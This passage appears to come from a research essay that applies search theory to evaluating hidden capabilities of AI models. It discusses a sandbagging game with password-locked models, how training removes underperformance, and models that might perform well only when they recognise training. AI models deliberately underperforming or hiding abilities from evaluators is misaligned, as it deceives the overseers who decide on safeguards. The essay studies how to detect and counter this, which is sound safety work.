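Training worked much better. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task. Taylor and colleagues confirmed this for Oak only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train on hacking tasks.

The same training also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration. Oak gained about 35 points on hacking tasks, although sandbagging had lowered its score by only 13. So a large gain doesn't show that a model was sandbagging or how much it was holding back.

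Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removal is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. But the reason for a low score still matters for interpreting other tests, because if a model sandbagged on one test, its failure on another is weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

The argument that training will work in general depends on three conditions set out by Redwood Research: if the model underperforms on the test, it must also underperform on the training tasks; the training must penalise underperformance; and the penalty must remove that underperformance.

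Selective sandbagging threatens the first condition. Redwood Research imagines a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the developer never trains on it. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on hacking tasks by 17 points because it underperformed broadly, but training Oak on other subjects did not improve its hacking. An evaluator can avoid this problem by training on the tested task itself, but then has to ask whether the training taught the skill.

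The second condition depends on people being able to recognise a poor answer or demonstrate a good one. Redwood Research notes that a person can spend a week on a demonstration that an AI agent would produce in five minutes, so human demonstrations may work until models are well beyond human level. But Taylor and colleagues warn that for open-ended research, nobody may be able to write a good example answer. Training can also penalise the wrong behaviour. When the blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared, but neither sandbagging model improved on the tests, and scores on most tasks fell.

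Redwood Research gives a reason for optimism about the third condition. If a model underperforms because it reasons that it should look safe, a few examples should be enough to make it drop that reasoning, since the change is simple. But a model might perform well whenever it recognises training and still underperform elsewhere. It might also avoid its best strategies during reinforcement learning, which would leave no good strategies to reward. Redwood Research suggests that people could name promising strategies and check that the model really tries them.

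No one has shown that models that developed sandbagging on their own would respond to training as Cedar and Oak did. Both came from the same original model, and both were password-locked. Taylor and colleagues think the locking may have made their abilities easier to recover. If suitable training exposed four fifths of the concealed cases in the worked example, the floor would fall from 0.041 to 0.0085. But four fifths is a guess, and success on two models provides little evidence about the true fraction.

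### Models that help the search

A model that cooperates can also make its capabilities easier to find, just as survivors in a raft can help searchers by firing flares. An evaluator can state a goal and let the model choose the approach, which may be one that no tester had considered.

Redwood Research gives reasons to expect this. Models have advantages over people, such as a very broad memory of the internet. A model might recognise the author of an anonymous account by style and subject matter, which a tester in a hurry probably wouldn't think to try. Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that no human would demonstrate, though there may be too many possible strategies to explore.

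A helpful model adds methods to the evaluator's list, which is like adding places to search. In the worked example, unlisted methods held a quarter of the weight, so no amount of effort could bring the residual probability below 0.097. If the model itself suggested half of those methods, this floor would fall to 0.051. If there were also a one-tenth chance that a model with the capability would conceal it and give no help, the floor would be 0.083. That is still lower than with a model that neither hides nor helps, so with these invented numbers the model's influence on the search is useful on balance.

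Users can ask the model for the same help. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to know a good method if the model can find one, so an evaluator who tries only methods that people devised will underestimate what unskilled users can achieve.

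## Which conclusions of search theory still hold

Some conclusions of search theory follow from Bayes' rule and hold for almost anything one might look for. Others depend on assumptions about lost objects that are true of a wreck but not of a capability of an AI model. The table shows whether each of six conclusions still holds for capabilities and which assumption determines this.

| Conclusion | Verdict for elicitation | Assumption responsible |
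|---|---|---|
| A failed search lowers the probability only as far as the search could have succeeded | Holds on average, but a near miss can raise the probability | The object is either there or not |
| A record of where and how hard one looked is part of the result | Holds, and the record must contain more | The object is in one place, whoever looks for it |
| Effort should go where it adds most to the chance of detection per unit cost | Holds if returns diminish and all finds are worth the same | The searcher knows the detection function |
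| A plan exists that is best at every moment | Fails if a method needs a minimum effort before it works | The searcher knows the detection function |
| Detection becomes certain with unlimited effort | Fails | The list of places is complete; the object does not react |
| One should stop when further effort costs more than it is expected to save | Holds for known methods, until conditions change | The list of places is complete; the object stays put |

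### What a failed search shows

If a search has probability M of missing a capability that is present, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the capability is present by M. Unlisted methods, concealment and doubt about a method's power all raise M, but the rule stays the same. Even an evaluator who can't calculate M can use it. If at least a third of the cases where the capability is present are out of reach of every method on the list, failed searches with those methods can't cut the odds to less than a third of what they were.

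The rule that a failed test lowers the probability of a capability holds on average, but a particular failure can raise it. Suppose a model with the capability passes a test half the time, comes close 40% of the time and fails early 10% of the time. A model without it never passes, comes close 10% of the time and fails early 90% of the time. If the initial probability that the capability is present is 0.30, a near miss raises it to 0.63 and an early failure lowers it to 0.05. An evaluator who records only that the model failed has to report 0.18 in both cases.

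The record also matters to whoever searches next. Iida's formula for the probabilities after a failure requires the total effort spent in each cell, not just the total for the whole search. In the worked example, suppose one evaluator has spent two units on prompting without success, and a second evaluator has two more units to spend. If the second evaluator knows where the first one looked, they put everything into the scaffold and fine-tuning, and the residual probability falls to 0.096 if they also fail. If they don't know, they start with prompting again, and the residual probability after both failures is 0.127. They would report 0.170, however, because they can't take the first search into account.

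A ship's log needs little more than positions, hours and the state of the sensor. An evaluator also has to record the number of attempts at each task, how far the failed attempts got, and the conditions that Carro and colleagues list.

### Where the next unit of effort should go

Ross (1968), in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, gives the rule for searches made in discrete steps. An object is in one of several boxes, and p_i is the current probability that it is in box i. A search of box i costs c_i, finds the object with probability α_i if it is there, and earns a reward R_i if it succeeds. If all the rewards are equal, the best policy at every step is either to search the box with the highest α_i p_i / c_i or to stop.

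When rewards are unequal, the best place to search first is not always the one with the highest chance of detection per unit cost. In one of Ross's examples, the object is in the first box with probability 3/4 and in the second with probability 1/4, and searching the right box always finds it. Finding it is worth nothing in the first box and 210 in the second. Searching the second box costs 10. If searching the first costs 5, the searcher should start there, because finding the object saves the cost of searching the second. If searching the first also costs 10, the searcher should start with the second, although the first still has three times the chance of detection per unit cost. An evaluator faces unequal rewards too, since a dangerous capability that anyone can elicit with a prompt is more urgent to find than one that takes an expensive training run to elicit.

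The rule also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort on a method adds less than the one before. It therefore fails for a training run like Sun and colleagues', which seems useless until it suddenly succeeds. Uncertainty about how well a method works is less of a problem, since Hall (1976) found conditions under which a rule of this kind remains best even when the chance of overlooking the object is random.

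An evaluator who distrusts the prior, or suspects that something is hiding, should instead make the chance of a miss the same for every method, which means giving more effort to methods that detect less easily. *Search Models with Continuous Effort under Various Criteria* (Nakai, 1988) derives this rule for a game in which a hider chooses a box and both sides know how well the searcher can detect in each. With three equally powerful methods, the rule gives the equal split from the discussion of hiding. If fine-tuning works at half the rate of the other two, it should get half the budget. Two units of effort in total then miss the capability 61% of the time, whichever method would reveal it. The searcher's problem is harder in *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2021), where the searcher must choose an ordered list of separate looks with no fixed length.

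### A plan that is best at every moment

In a search for a wreck, one plan is often the best no matter when the search stops, so the searcher doesn't need to know the budget in advance. Hong (2022) notes in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* that such a plan also makes the search as likely as possible to end early. When the search area is divided into separate cells, such a plan is guaranteed to exist if the detection functions are continuous and have diminishing returns.

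Without diminishing returns, there may be no single plan that is best for every budget. Suppose that, in the worked example, fine-tuning reveals nothing until the evaluator has put 1.5 units of effort into it, and then reveals the capability for certain if fine-tuning is the method that works. With a budget of 2.9 units, the best plan is to put no effort into fine-tuning, but with 3 units it is to put in half the budget. Effort already used on prompting can't be moved to fine-tuning, so the evaluator can't follow both plans and has to know the budget before starting.

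Even when such a plan exists, it is best only according to the searcher's own prior. Hong's *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) compares the detection probability calculated from that prior with the true detection probability, which depends only on the sensor and on how much effort goes to the object's actual location. Under mild conditions, for any prior and its best plan, some other prior leads to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. If the searcher's prior gave a wrong cell a higher probability than the right one, swapping the two probabilities produces such a prior.

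Hong's *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) gives an example with two cells, in which the searcher assigns a probability of 2/3 to the cell that holds the object. With two units of effort, the searcher's best plan has a 65% chance of success by their own beliefs and a true chance of 74%. A plan that favours the same cell more strongly has a 63% chance by their beliefs but a true chance of 82%. However, if the object were in the other cell, switching to this second plan would lower the true chance from 48% to 26%. The searcher can't know which plan is better without knowing where the object is. Hong concludes that finding the truly best plan is an unsolvable problem, since that plan would put all the effort in the right cell from the start.

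Hong also considers a team whose members disagree about the prior. They can average their priors and make one plan, or make a plan from each prior and average the plans. Averaging the priors is at least as good when judged by the averaged prior, but averaging the plans can do better given where the object actually is. In the two-cell example, it does better because it happens to send more effort to the cell that contains the object, and it would do worse if the object were in the other cell.

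These results mean that an evaluator's plan can be optimal given the evaluator's beliefs and still have a poor chance of finding the capability. If someone later elicits the capability by fine-tuning, that doesn't prove the evaluator was wrong to start with prompts.

### What unlimited effort can achieve

Hong's 2026 paper proves that the searcher's best plan is almost certain to find a stationary object eventually, even if the prior was poor. The proof assumes that the prior gives some weight to the object's true location, that searching has diminishing returns, and that enough effort in any place can make detection of an object there as likely as one wants.

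Elicitation may meet none of these conditions. A method that isn't on the list has no weight of its own. Hong (2023) notes that the true detection probability is then zero, and cites the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where misinformation made the initial model wrong. Returns may not diminish, and the object may move.

The condition that detection can approach certainty in every place is easy to overlook. Hong left it out in 2022 when proving a similar result about the searcher's own detection probability. The 2026 paper adds it and gives a detection function that violates it,

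c(1 − exp(−z)), with c below 1.

If in a tenth of cases a model conceals a capability from every behavioural test, each method has exactly this function, with c = 0.9. The same is true of a set of methods that all fail for the same reason in a tenth of cases. More effort brings the chance of detection closer to 90% but never above it.

Even when all the conditions hold, the probability of detection may approach 1 very slowly. With a detection rate of 1, reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes 4.6 units of effort. With the greatest uncertainty about the sensor that was considered earlier (ν = 1 in Richardson and Belkin's formula), it takes 99 units.

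### When to stop

The stopping rule works when an evaluator can add effort in small amounts, such as one more prompt. But many elicitation methods require a large minimum effort, such as a full training run.

Ross shows how this can make a searcher stop too early. An object is in one of two boxes, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object is worth 100. If the object is in the first box, a search there always finds it; if it is in the second, a search there finds it 65% of the time. The first search returns at most 40 on average, so it doesn't seem worth its cost, and planning two searches ahead gives the same answer. Yet the searcher should begin, because if the first box is empty, the object must be in the second, where each search returns 65 on average. Searching the first box once and then the second until the object turns up gains almost 4 on average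 after costs.

*Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* comes closer to the evaluator's situation because it includes a location that the searcher can't search and a penalty for stopping without finding the object. Under a condition on the size of the penalty, the searcher can find the best time to stop by looking as many steps ahead as there are searchable locations. An evaluator with three methods should therefore consider plans of at least three tests before stopping, not only the next test.

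The rule also covers only the methods on the evaluator's list, so an evaluator who follows it can stop searching when inventing a new method would still be worthwhile.

### Acting on an empty search

An evaluator who stops without finding anything still has to recommend something. Whereabouts search, a branch of search theory, deals with a similar problem. The searcher has a fixed budget and, if the search fails, must guess where the object is. They win by either finding it or guessing correctly.

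In Tognetti's *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search* (1968), the object is equally likely to be in any of n areas, and the searcher may make n searches. The best strategy is to leave one area out, search the others, and name the unsearched area if the search fails. Kadane's *Optimal Whereabouts Search* (1971) shows more generally that the best plan never searches the area the searcher will name, since the searcher wins anyway if the object is there. Nakai proves the same for cases where the searcher can divide effort freely. To choose which area to leave out, the searcher finds the best search of the remaining areas for each possible choice and compares the results. *Optimal Whereabouts Search for a Moving Target* extends the method to moving targets.

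A developer can guard against a method without testing it, much as a searcher can name a place without searching it. Suppose the developer in the worked example keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model. As long as this holds, a capability that only fine-tuning reveals does no harm, and testing for it wastes effort. If two units of effort on the original plan find nothing, the probability that the model has a capability that customers can reach is 0.113. Moving the fine-tuning effort to prompting and the scaffold lowers it to 0.101. Where a developer can guard against a method cheaply and reliably, evaluators should concentrate on the methods that customers will be able to use. This advice does not apply if the weights might leak, because the guard could then fail.

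Whereabouts search also suggests checking in advance whether an empty search would change the decision. Suppose that safeguards would prevent all the harm from a capability and cost 15% as much as that harm. The developer should add them if the residual probability is above 0.15. In the original example, an evaluator with two units of effort can't lower that probability below 0.170. The developer would add the safeguards whether the search succeeded or failed, so the search has no value for this decision. An empty search would need 2.45 units of effort to lower the probability to 0.15. A partial search may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as showing which safeguards the model needs.

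The purpose of a search can also change where one should look. Nakai gives the example of a scout, who must report the enemy's position correctly but doesn't necessarily have to make contact. Pierce (1978), in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, compared how much a searcher learns about the object's location from different plans. Over a broad middle range of search effort, the searcher learned most from the plan with the best chance of detection. With very large amounts of effort, the searcher learned most from the best whereabouts plan, which maximizes the chance of stating the location correctly. An evaluator should therefore know whether the aim is to find a capability, choose safeguards or write a report before dividing up the effort.

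### The corrections combined

The worked example can include concealment, unlisted methods and later appearance at once. Let the model conceal the capability from every behavioural test in a tenth of the cases in which it is present. Of the remaining nine tenths, let a quarter belong to unlisted methods. The search then can't reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.325 of the cases. With m for the chance that the original three-method search misses a capability it can reach,

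M = 0.325 + 0.675m.

After the best two units of effort, m is 0.479 and the residual probability is 0.217, compared with 0.170 in the original example. With unlimited effort, m falls to zero and the residual probability to

0.30 × 0.325 / (0.30 × 0.325 + 0.70) = 0.0975 / 0.7975 = 0.122.

If a capability that isn't yet available has a 3% chance of becoming available each month, the probability that it is available after a year is 1 − 0.878 × 0.97^12, or 0.39.

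These corrections also change the decision about safeguards. At a limit of 0.15, the developer now needs an empty search of 5.9 units, instead of 2.45, to go without them. At a limit of 0.10, the original example required 3.8 units, but now no amount of effort with the listed methods is enough. The developer should plan to add the safeguards or pay for methods that are not on the list.

These inputs are all invented, so the table shows how much the result changes when each one is halved or doubled while the others stay the same.

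| Input changed | After unlimited effort | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.122 | 0.39 |
| Prior of 0.15 | 0.054 | 0.34 |
| Prior of 0.60 | 0.328 | 0.53 |
| Concealment in 5% of cases | 0.110 | 0.38 |
| Concealment in 20% of cases | 0.146 | 0.41 |
| 12.5% of the remaining weight on unlisted methods | 0.083 | 0.36 |
| 50% of the remaining weight on unlisted methods | 0.191 | 0.44 |
| Monthly chance of arrival of 1.5% | 0.122 | 0.27 |
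| Monthly chance of arrival of 6% | 0.122 | 0.58 |

The prior matters most on the day of the test, followed by the weight on unlisted methods, but after a year the monthly chance of arrival matters most. Concealment has the smallest effect, partly because its starting value is low. If it occurred in half of all cases, unlimited effort would leave a probability of 0.211.

As before, the effort spent on the original search makes little difference a year later. Two units of effort leave the probability at 0.46, and unlimited effort leaves it at 0.39. A second test after six months lowers the probability at the end of the year to 0.27, if the test would find every capability that had appeared since the first one and it finds nothing. An evaluator with money for either a much longer first search or a good second one should usually save it for the second, provided the developer can still act on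 the result.

### Search or estimation

Search theory needs so many changes to fit latent capabilities that it may not be the right framework. The alternative is to treat elicitation as measuring a quantity, such as the highest success rate that a given group of users could get from a model on a set of tasks. Each test gives a lower bound on that rate, unless the result is inflated by sampling error or by skill that the test itself taught the model. The evaluator takes the best result and adds a margin, such as Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer, for what better elicitation might achieve.

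Because capabilities come in degrees, evaluators could require a margin between a model's best score and the danger threshold, and set its size from experience with earlier models. Suppose the best score is 30%, the threshold is 50%, and the scores of 20 earlier models rose after their evaluations, but only one rose by more than 20 points. That suggests about a 5% chance that this model will cross the threshold, although with only 20 models the 95% upper bound on that chance is 22%.

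Estimation still requires deciding where to look. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a searcher who wants the best of several uncertain options and pays to inspect each one. Ignoring delays, an option's reservation value is the value at which the expected improvement from inspecting the option equals the cost. As *Pandoras box* summarises the rule, the searcher inspects options in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining reservation value.

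Suppose prompting has given a success rate of 20%, and each extra percentage point the evaluator discovers is worth 1. Testing a scaffold costs 10 and gives 10% or 50% with equal probability. Its reservation value is 30, because 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 10. Fine-tuning costs 5 and gives 20% with probability 0.9 or 90% with probability 0.1. Its reservation value is 40, because 0.1 × (90 − 40) = 5. The evaluator should try fine-tuning first, although its average result is lower (27% against 30%), because it could reach 90%.

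Weitzman's rule fits elicitation imperfectly. It assumes that the options are independent, but one elicitation method's result often helps to predict another's. It also assumes that the searcher keeps only one option, but evaluators can combine a scaffold with fine-tuning. Weitzman's searcher also can't take an option without inspecting it. The rule's simplicity depends on this restriction, which *Pandoras box* drops. A developer who adds safeguards against an untested method does something similar to taking an uninspected option, as in whereabouts search.

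A search for a lost object ends with the first success, but someone estimating a success rate should keep testing. A model that completes an attack once in a hundred attempts may need different safeguards from one that succeeds nine times in ten. The extra tests are unnecessary if the developer would withhold the model in either case.

Search and estimation also differ in how they treat a near miss. If a model never finishes a 32-step attack but usually gets past step 25, an estimator would add a margin to that result and might call for safeguards at once. A search that records only whether the capability was found would record the same result for this model as for one that stops at step 2. Search theory can be repaired to use the near miss through Bayes' rule, but this requires knowing how likely each kind of failure is with and without the capability, which amounts to another form of estimation.

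Search theory gives better guidance than the estimator when every score is close to zero. Suppose all the listed methods give 0% and past gains were usually below 15 points. Adding a 15-point margin would keep the model well below a 50% threshold, so the estimator would recommend release. But Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models could also score near 0% until a single demonstration restored most of their skill, and a margin based on ordinary models would be far too small for them. An evaluator using search theory would ask which methods could still reveal such a capability, and would try fine-tuning before trusting the 0% scores.

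The better choice depends on what evaluators know about how a model's performance changes. If scores rise gradually with effort, and evaluators have records of how much earlier models' scores later rose, estimation uses more of the evidence and warns a developer earlier. If performance might jump when the model gets a missing tool, evaluators try a new method, or the model stops concealing its ability, a margin based on gradual gains is misleading. GPT-6 Astra's gain from a better harness on ARC-AGI-3 was larger than most margins would allow for. An evaluator can use both approaches by reporting the best score with a margin for improvements to the methods tried, and separately reporting the probability that some untried method would produce a jump.
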